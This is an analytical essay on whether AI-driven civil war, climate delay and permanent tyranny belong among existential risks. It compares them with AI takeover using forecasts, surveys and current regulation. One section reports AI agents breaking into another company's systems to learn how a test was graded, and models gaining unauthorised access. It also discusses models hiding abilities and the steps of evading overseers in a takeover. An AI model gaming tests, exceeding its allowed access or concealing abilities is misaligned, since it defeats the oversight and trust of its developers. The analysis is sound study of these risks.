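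MacAskill is less worried about the heat. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues, much as Halstead does, that the tropics would suffer the worst damage, and adds that frozen land further from the equator would become usable. He was explaining why climate change would be unlikely to cause a collapse, but the argument also applies to recovery, which could begin in a few favourable places. Some damage would continue after industry stopped. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment that lists the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets among six parts of the climate system likely to pass a tipping point at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. Sea level would then rise slowly enough for most people to move inland, though they would lose ports and good farmland.

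Blocked climate action could therefore make it harder to recover from a collapse caused by some other disaster, because survivors would have a hotter planet and less fuel. But the five-year worldwide delay considered earlier would add only about 0.09°C of warming, so it would probably have little effect on their chances of recovery.

Survivors would also inherit weapons, including around 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads by Kemp's count. Many would stop working as designed within a few decades because they contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that loses half its radioactivity every twelve years. Their plutonium would remain usable for tens of thousands of years, so a new state could build bombs without producing its own plutonium. Humanity might therefore recover and then destroy itself in a later war.

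Even a lasting recovery could be a poor one. The expected-value definition of an existential catastrophe makes it possible to include this. Let r be the chance that people rebuild, and g the value of the rebuilt civilisation's prospects as a share of those humanity had before. If a future without recovery is worth nothing, then

share of expected value lost = 1 − r × g

If a collapsed society has a 90 per cent chance of recovering, and the new civilisation's prospects are as good as the old one's, the collapse destroys 10 per cent of the expected value, far too little to count as an existential catastrophe. If the new prospects are only half as good, it destroys 55 per cent, which counts if the threshold is a 50 per cent loss but not if it is 90 per cent. A collapse could therefore be existential even if people would almost certainly rebuild, if what they built would be much worse.

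MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If he is right, an industrial civilisation rebuilt after a collapse might keep slavery. His notes include an estimate that well over three-quarters of people alive at the end of the eighteenth century lived in some form of bondage, including slavery and serfdom, compared with about 0.5 per cent today, including forced marriage. But a second civilisation could also turn out better than the first, and we have only one case to judge from.

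### Why a modern collapse might be different

Kemp finds that past collapses were often good for ordinary people, which gives some support to optimists about recovery. His essay *The rewards of ruin* notes that skeletons across continental Europe became taller after Rome fell, which suggests better diets and less disease. Tax collectors no longer took people's grain, and fewer people lived in crowded cities. After Somalia's dictatorship fell in 1991, during a civil war, infant mortality dropped by 24 per cent and deaths in childbirth by 30 per cent within a decade. Most measures of welfare improved more there than in neighbouring countries that had kept their governments.

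He doesn't expect the next collapse to be so benign. Under what he calls the Somalia-Denmark rule, a collapse does more harm if the state was helpful and its citizens relied on it. People also rely on much more than the state. The average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including fuel and electricity, compared with about 4,000 for a hunter-gatherer in ice-age Europe. More than half of humanity lives in cities, and wheat, rice and maize provide about two-thirds of the world's food energy.

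A worldwide collapse would be harder to escape than a regional one, because refugees would have fewer safe places to go. Syria's civil war killed about 656,500 people but displaced about 14 million. Kemp thinks people in ancient collapses also mostly moved away, which would mean that historians have often mistaken migration for death.

In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer reports that Kemp compares modern civilisation to a ladder that loses its rungs as people climb, so that they have further to fall. This is a strong argument that a modern collapse would kill more people, but a weaker one that the collapse would be permanent, because the people who depended most on modern systems would be the most likely to die, and many survivors would already know how to live without those systems.

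The British and American publishers of *Goliath's Curse* describe the danger differently, and the difference matters because only an irreversible collapse would count as an existential catastrophe. Penguin advertises the book in Britain with the claim that a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible", while Penguin Random House's American page describes it only as "long-lasting". In his essay, Kemp writes that a future collapse would probably be far worse than earlier ones, which is compatible with either description.

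### A tyranny that never ends

Humanity could also lose its future without a collapse if rulers used surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep power permanently, as Bales suggests they might. Wismayer reports that Kemp calls such a future the "Silicon Goliath".

History suggests that permanence would be very hard to achieve. In Kemp's database of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years, the average state lasted 326 years, and empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged only 155. If a state's chance of ending were the same every year, an average lifespan of 326 years would imply a yearly chance of 1 in 326. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, more than 4,000 times lower.

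AI might remove several of the things that have brought states down. Surveillance could expose plotters before they acted, and a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Automated weapons would remove the need for soldiers, who might refuse orders. Such a refusal helped defeat the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, when members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. Even a dictator's death might change little if AI systems went on enforcing the dictator's wishes. MacAskill takes this possibility seriously because people can copy software exactly and move it to new machines as old ones wear out.

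The regime would still have to survive natural disasters, quarrels among its rulers and its own mistakes. It would also need AI systems that stayed obedient for thousands of years, and if they didn't, the result could be an AI takeover instead. These difficulties make a permanent tyranny look unlikely. History is a poor guide to how unlikely, though, because no past government had machines that could do the work of its police and soldiers.

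Civil war could make such a tyranny more likely. Kemp argues that most of the violence after a collapse comes from small groups trying to build a new state. He cites a study of 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Near East that found two main waves of violence, one when the first states formed and another when new states replaced the fallen Bronze Age empires. People exhausted by fighting may also accept a ruler they would once have resisted. Thomas Hobbes, who spent eleven years in exile in France around the time of the English Civil War, concluded that almost any government was better than none.

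War can also destroy tyrannies, as it did in Somalia. A permanent tyranny would have to cover the whole world, or at least prevent any other country from ever challenging it. A civil war in one country would leave other governments in place and might ruin the power stations, data centres and factories that the winner would need to control everyone else. A worldwide collapse would make such a tyranny even harder to establish, since an automated police state can't run without electricity and chips.

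The danger would be greatest if one side quickly won a civil war in a country far ahead of its rivals in AI and captured the technology intact. The winners could then use it to watch and control the population, with the recent war as an excuse. A long war between evenly matched sides would be more likely to destroy the country's lead.

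## Whether calling these harms small is itself speculation

Nobody has measured the chance that a civil war would end in permanent tyranny, or that a collapsed society would fail to rebuild. Anyone who calls those chances small is guessing about the future. People who want AI's harm to society on the list of existential risks can therefore argue as follows:

1. People leave AI-driven civil war and blocked climate action off the list because they think these harms are very unlikely to end humanity's future.
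2. That judgement is a forecast of how an unprecedented technology will affect societies over many decades.
3. Nobody can check such a forecast against experience, so it is speculation.
4. The paperclip scenario is speculation too, but people put it on the list.
5. To be consistent, they should include both dangers or neither.

The first step is mostly right. Some of the case for excluding these harms is about definitions, since a civil war that stays inside one country is not an existential catastrophe, however likely it is. But the claim that a war would stay inside one country is a forecast.

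Many critics of the takeover scenario would accept the fourth step. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in a large survey that asked about extinction. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern.

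Forecasts about AI can also quickly prove wrong, which supports the second and third steps. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic.

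The argument is most convincing if it stops before the fifth step. People who call AI's harm to society small should admit how unsure they are and allow as much room for error as they do when they discuss takeover. It doesn't follow that the two risks are equally large, or that both belong on the same list.

### Why uncertainty does not make the risks equal

Someone can be very unsure how large two existential risks are and still have good reason to think one is larger than the other. Similarly, a traveller who knows nothing about an airline can't say how likely its next flight is to arrive late or to crash, but can be confident that it is more likely to arrive late.

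Suppose someone thinks that AI-driven instability adds between 0.001 and 1 percentage points to existential risk, and that the risk of AI takeover is between 0.1 and 20 per cent. These wide ranges overlap. If the probability is spread evenly over each range on a logarithmic scale, and the two risks are independent, there is about a 7 per cent chance that instability is the larger risk.

These ranges are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would put the risk of takeover near zero, and then instability could easily be the larger risk. That person would have a reason for the ranking, but calling both risks speculative gives no reason to rank either above the other or to treat them as equal.

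### Probably small and small on average

Uncertainty does make a small estimate less reassuring. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that AI's harm to society adds 0.01 per cent to existential risk, but gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that it adds 5 per cent. The average is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%

The average is six times the figure this person thinks is almost certainly right, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the view they almost entirely reject. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the harm should use the average. Evidence that the harm is probably tiny may not be enough to show that it is tiny on average.

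Halstead's very low estimate for climate change has the same weakness. Bostrom argued that when a scientific analysis finds a disaster unlikely, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake.

The same reasoning also raises estimates of takeover. Suppose the person is 99 per cent sure that the risk of takeover is 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. The average is about 0.6 per cent, again six times the likelier figure. The risk of takeover is therefore still ten times the other risk, as it was before averaging.

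Averaging narrows the gap only if people have more doubt about one estimate than the other. If the person gave the higher figure for society a 10 per cent chance, the average would be about 0.51 per cent, close to the figure for takeover. The comparison therefore depends on how much credence the higher figure deserves. To add five percentage points of existential risk through civil war, AI would have to raise the chance of a war by, say, 25 percentage points, and the war would have to raise existential risk by 20 percentage points. The evidence on feeds and chatbots gives little support for the first number, and we have no record from which to estimate the second for a nuclear-armed state. A 1 per cent credence may be defensible, but 10 per cent looks hard to justify through civil war alone.

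Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives infinity, so even the most remote danger outweighs every ordinary problem. The calculations above avoid this because they average probabilities and don't treat any loss as infinite. But they still depend on somebody choosing the 1 per cent, and anyone who wants a larger result can get it by choosing a higher probability.

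A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* describes conversations in which people speak as if dangerous AI were likely and close. When the reader doubts it, they answer that even a small probability would justify research, then go back to speaking as if it were likely. Someone who warns of AI-driven civil war could do the same. A small average risk can justify studying a danger without justifying telling the public to expect it.

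### Civil wars, inflation and elections

One reply to the argument is that past civil wars give us some evidence of how dangerous civil war is. None of the 127 that began between 1945 and 1999 ended civilisation, though few resembled a war that split a nuclear-armed state, and none happened in a world with today's AI.

The choice of comparison can decide the answer. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten imagines a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who predicts that gunpowder weapons will one day destroy whole cities and calls for a committee to prevent it. The engineer is right in the long run, but nobody in 1400 could have done anything useful about nuclear weapons. A second engineer worries about cannon that could soon break through the city's walls, as Ottoman cannon did in 1453. The blog's author replied that such comparisons mostly repeat what people already think, because the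 conclusion depends on whether they compare AI to something people were right or wrong to fear.

AI is unprecedented, but so were printing and radio. Printed pamphlets helped spread the religious quarrels that led to some of Europe's deadliest wars, and radio helped the organisers of the Rwandan genocide, yet Europe and Rwanda both rebuilt. Anyone who thinks these precedents don't apply to AI has to name a feature of it that would remove whatever limited the earlier disasters. One candidate is automated police that never refuse an order. Such police would make permanent tyranny more likely, but they would do little to make an ordinary civil war permanent.

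Experience is even less help in judging the risk of AI takeover. The long record of recoveries from civil wars is some evidence that the next one will be survivable. But nobody has ever built a machine more capable than people at nearly everything, so the absence of past takeovers mostly reflects the absence of machines that could attempt one.

Another reply is that the argument would put almost anything on the list of existential risks. High inflation can ruin savers, discredit a government and help extremists into power. A bad election can give a reckless leader control of nuclear weapons. Most people think neither is likely to end humanity's future, but that is also a forecast, and nobody can be certain where either would lead. By the same five steps, inflation and elections would be existential risks, and a list that included them would not help anyone decide what to work on.

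Defenders of the argument can answer that inflation and elections have happened many times, so there is good evidence about how they usually end, while AI is new. That distinction is reasonable, but the argument now depends on what AI in particular could do to a society and why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh, Bales and others try to answer those questions.

### What if AI makes societies safer?

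The argument is about how large AI's effect on society is, and it rests on the assumption that the effect is harmful. But AI might also make civil war less likely, for instance by raising incomes or talking people out of conspiracy theories.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026, in which 57.5 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The figures were 69.8 per cent for superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and 42 per cent for the public. These answers don't settle whether AI raises existential risk, because a country can benefit on the whole and still become more vulnerable to a rare disaster.

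A calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose that without AI, political instability would carry an existential risk of 0.1 per cent. AI can't lower that risk below zero, so it can remove at most 0.1 percentage points, but it could add much more. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AI halves the risk and a 10 per cent chance that it raises it to 1 per cent, the average becomes

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.145%

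AI would then probably make society safer, but it would still increase the risk on average. If the bad outcome had a 5 per cent chance instead, the average would be slightly below the original 0.1 per cent. So not knowing whether AI helps or harms is no reason to assume that the effects cancel out or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Some evidence suggests that experts see a wider range of political outcomes if AI advances quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about the world's ten largest economies, two of which, China and Russia, are currently authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two more would become authoritarian. Forecasters who gave higher numbers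 argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. An authoritarian government need not be permanent or start a civil war, but these forecasts suggest that the bad outcomes are not negligible.

### Why some worries last longer than others

People may worry most about the risks they understand least. Ben Garfinkel observed on a forum for effective altruists that the dangers the existential risk community ranks highest are roughly the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone hearing of a possible danger for the first time might reasonably give it a 10 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe. If research could then settle the question, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that they would worry less. Worry therefore tends to persist for the dangers that researchers can't study.

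Suppose there are ten possible dangers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being real. Researchers can find out the truth about five of them and, on average, will dismiss four or five. The other five will keep their 10 per cent estimates and make up most of any list of the greatest threats, although at the start they were no more likely to be real than the five that were investigated.

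It's still rational to worry more about the five that remain. Nobody knows which of them would have been dismissed, so 10 per cent is the best estimate available. Garfinkel makes the same point about AI. Someone who expects clearer thinking to make AI takeover look less dangerous still can't rule out that it would look more dangerous. They may sensibly give it more attention than a danger scientists have studied thoroughly.

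Climate change fits this pattern well. Researchers have models, a record of past temperatures and examples of how people live in different climates. As they narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity, Ord's estimate of the existential risk fell. Social media feeds fit too, since experiments found smaller effects on hostility than many critics had expected.

Researchers have studied only parts of the route from AI to catastrophe. They can measure whether a social media feed makes people more hostile, and they can count civil wars, but they can't run an experiment on whether a divided nuclear power would destroy civilisation. The accumulative hypothesis is even harder to test, because nobody has said how much disruption a society can take. Someone who calls all these harms small because the measured effects are small may be ignoring the unmeasured parts that carry most of the risk.

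The same caution applies to high estimates of takeover risk. When Garfinkel wrote, the evidence consisted largely of analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that played video games. Researchers now have much more evidence, but it is not always easy to interpret. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. Faster research matters for takeover because it could produce dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. Much of the private evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

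Garfinkel also notes that people's starting assumptions matter more when evidence is weak. Some people ask for evidence that AI *won't* kill everyone, as if the chance were about even until someone proved otherwise. Others, including Garfinkel, start from a low figure and want arguments for raising it. The dispute about civil war has the same form. People who think it is speculative to call the harm small want evidence that it is small, while their opponents want evidence that it is large.

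### What forecasters expect

There are now many numerical forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments about existential risks. Its forecasts predate ChatGPT's release, so they are useful mainly as a record of what people thought then. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and reported on this in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Grace's survey covered thousands of AI researchers, and the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* cites its median. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave estimates before a conference.

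The table gives the median for each group, along with the expert forecasts from May and June 2026.

| Forecasters | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics in the group of 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts in the group of 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
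| AI researchers in Grace's survey | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | About 5% |
| Existential risk and AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

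The last two forecasts are the newest, but they cover a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, not extinction. People would probably recover from such a global catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction from AI were between a sixth and a quarter of the estimates for a disaster on that smaller scale. If the same ratio held in 2026, the experts' figure for rapid progress would imply about a 2 per cent chance of extinction. This conversion is rough because the two groups and their questions differed.

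Some individuals give much higher figures. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of AI takeover, expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* also quotes Hinton suggesting 10 per cent within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent on another.

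Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. People who attend a conference on existential risk have mostly chosen their careers because they think the danger is serious. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed AI researchers more broadly and found that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns they described in their own words. This is compatible with Grace's 5 per cent, because a researcher could think that extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about harms that are nearly certain.

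The concerned and sceptical members of the group of 22 started with estimates more than a hundredfold apart, and discussion didn't bring them much closer. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned experts 40 per cent, that AI would eventually cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

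The newest panel thought serious but limited disasters much more likely than enormous ones. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes. Kasirzadeh's story begins with disruptions of this sort, but the forecasts show that experts can consider them likely without expecting them to end in worldwide catastrophe.

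Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as AI's share of the risk. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI. Some of those who gave a larger share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it's hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought that most of the danger from causes such as war would exist anyway. Civil wars raise a similar question of whether to count every war in which AI played a part or only the risk that AI adds.

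Forecasts of AI progress have had mixed success. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Forecasters who expect slow progress may therefore be underestimating both the risks to society and the risk of AI takeover.

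None of these surveys seems to include a question about how much AI-driven civil war or delayed climate action adds to existential risk. Neither people who call those harms small nor people who disagree can cite a panel of forecasters on this.

### What people have observed so far

To take over, an AI would have to pursue a goal its developers did not want, evade or overpower the people trying to stop it, and keep control. In 2026, several AI systems did things that resemble the first step.

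*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, while taking a test, got access to the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how the test was graded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to real systems, so Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence that a model would knowingly attack a real target.

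Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such agents will inevitably cause catastrophe. They point out that the agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their actions. That gives companies and governments a chance to respond. But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks.

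Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" that month. Anthropic also listed limitations of its assessment, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

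METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

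A risk that is low because AI systems lack certain abilities could rise as they gain them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. For example, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

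Nobody has observed the later steps of a takeover. Richards and colleagues argue that an AI could do without people only if mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping were fully automated, and that each step towards this would give people a chance to intervene. No such economy exists, which is a good reason to think that an AI couldn't survive human extinction today. However, an AI whose only goal was control could keep people working for it.

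People have also observed the early steps of AI's harm to society. Ranked feeds can favour angry political posts, chatbots can change opinions, and online hostility contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. But nobody has traced a civil war mainly to AI, and the evidence for this scenario, like the evidence for a takeover, stops well before the catastrophe. The missing steps in a takeover depend largely on abilities that are improving quickly, whereas going from unrest to permanent collapse would require societies to fail in a way that no civil war on record has caused.

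Evidence against an AI takeover can also be evidence for a different harm. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI agents, despite their great abilities, are at present too unreliable for a takeover. Most ways of making them reliable would involve reorganising human work around them, and Skorburg worries about that reorganisation more than about a rebellion. Franzen also fears takeover less than he fears people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Both could be right about which harm is more likely without having given a reason to expect that harm to be permanent.

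## What the label changes in law, company policy and research priorities

The main rules for advanced AI don't depend on whether a danger is existential. They cover disasters far too small to threaten humanity's future, but most still leave out civil war and blocked climate action. That is largely because they focus on what a particular AI model can do or has done, and few people expect to trace a civil war to one model.

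### Which rules cover civil war or climate delay

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". Ord's threshold for a global catastrophe, a tenth of everyone alive, is about 16 million times as high as 50 deaths.

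The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A civil war would kill more than 50 people, but a chatbot that had spent years turning people against their neighbours would have done none of these things, and neither would a model that wrote climate disinformation. The law doesn't cover most recommender systems anyway, because it applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

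The law might cover the event that sets off a collapse, such as the cyberattack on power grids in Kasirzadeh's MISTER story. The attack would count if an AI system carried it out alone, but apparently not if criminals supervised the system throughout, even though the damage would be the same. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover lawful federal surveillance that gradually led to a permanent tyranny. A state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, but it need not do so for the definition of catastrophic risk.

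The European Union's rules are broader. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* counts foreseeable harm to democratic processes as a systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts wrote a voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four dangers from their most advanced models: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

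Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The examples they have to consider include risks to the environment and to democratic processes, concentration of power, and radicalising content. In principle, the code could therefore cover both AI-driven civil war and blocked climate action, and a company would have to consider them before anything had gone wrong.

But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Electricity use probably doesn't qualify, since ordinary data centres also need power. A company could also consider the effect on democracy, decide that its model posed no systemic risk, and do nothing more. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complained that the code mentions democracy only under manipulation, and in terms too abstract to act on. The code also mentions democracy in its list of examples,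 but the wording is vague.

For recommender systems, the more relevant European law is the Digital Services Act of 2022. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services, including their recommender systems, harm civic discourse, elections or public security, and must take steps to reduce any such risks. These duties apply without proof that a particular post caused a riot. The Act comes closest to covering the risk that recommender systems contribute to civil war, and it applies whether or not unrest counts as an existential risk.

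The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence for governments and creates no legal duties. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Influence and manipulation come under malicious use, while the systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report therefore covers several early steps toward civil war but has no separate category for civil war or climate policy.

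AI companies have disagreed about how to treat manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Its recent models had already reached a "medium" level of risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on severe harm, by which OpenAI means a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or one that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

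AI-driven civil war is severe enough, but it does badly on most of the other criteria. Propagandists could already stir up hatred in 2021. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of war from a model's score on a persuasion test. Distrust also usually grows slowly enough for people to respond. Delayed climate action does badly for much the same reasons, although the warming itself would be very hard to reverse.

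According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion often needs a response from society but denied that this excuses OpenAI. The first version of the framework reserved its highest level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is far beyond what today's chatbots can do. If such a model ever existed, it would be much too late to start a public education campaign.

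In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a warning level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Such misuse could include a deliberate campaign to start a civil war, but not a product that divides people as a side effect.

OpenAI (2026) announced another framework in May, designed to meet the requirements of California's law and the European code. It covers harmful manipulation, a year after the company removed manipulation from another of its formal risk policies. OpenAI apparently included it because the European code listed it, not because anyone had decided it was existential.

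| Law or policy | Civil war | Delayed climate action | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it results from a listed kind of incident | No | A single incident involving an advanced model |
| EU code of practice | Partly, through manipulation and democratic processes | Possibly, as harm to the environment | What an advanced model could do |
| Digital Services Act | Largely, through civic discourse and public security | Only through its effect on public debate | Yearly assessments by large platforms |
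| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Some early steps | No separate category | Evidence for governments, without legal duties |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | No | Measurable abilities that could cause severe harm |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Only through deliberate manipulation | Unlikely | A set level of manipulative ability |

### Why slow harm is hard to regulate

Suppose AI raises the chance of a civil war over ten years from 10 to 12 per cent, and the war then happens. If AI never prevents a war that would otherwise have occurred, the chance that this one would not have happened without AI is

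(12 − 10) / 12 = 1/6

A court that asked whether AI had probably made the difference would have to answer no, because a yes would require AI to have more than doubled the chance of war. If ten companies had contributed equally, the chance that a given company had made the difference would be about 1 in 60. SB 53 requires only a material contribution, which may be easier to prove, but the deaths would still have to result from one of the kinds of incident the law lists.

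Rules for reporting incidents also suit sudden events better than gradual ones. Under the European code, a company must describe the chain of events that led to a serious incident and the model's outputs that contributed to it. Its first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days for serious harm to people's health, property or the environment. These deadlines make sense for a power cut, but a country doesn't stop trusting its elections on a particular day. The growth of American polarisation that Stray and colleagues describe took four decades, but signatories need only keep their records for five years.

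Early warnings matter most for harm that builds up slowly. Under the European code, companies are asked to report relevant patterns they notice, including patterns in near misses. In California, by contrast, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

Safety thresholds usually apply to one model at a time. Suppose 50 models each raise the chance of civil war by 0.04 percentage points. Together they add two points, but a rule against releasing any model that added 0.1 points would allow all of them. The European code also requires measurable risk levels for manipulation. A company could base these levels on how far a model shifts opinions in an experiment, but nobody knows how large a shift would make a civil war noticeably more likely.

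Narrow rules do have advantages. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen, and a regulator can check the results. It would be much harder to say what a duty to prevent civil war requires of a company, and officials could use such a duty to control what people read.

Calling AI-driven unrest an existential risk could make a permanent tyranny more likely, because governments that treated divisive posts as a threat to humanity would have a stronger excuse for censorship and surveillance. In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call it securitisation when leaders present an issue as a threat to a group's existence to justify measures that the public would otherwise reject. Governments already cut off communications in the name of public order. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries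 in 2024, many during protests or conflicts. The risk of abuse is a reason to use the label carefully even if AI-driven unrest does carry some existential risk.

Kasirzadeh argues that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which danger can build up unnoticed. For a sudden takeover, she recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated emergency response. For gradual harm, she recommends keeping central oversight of advanced AI and adding a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find.

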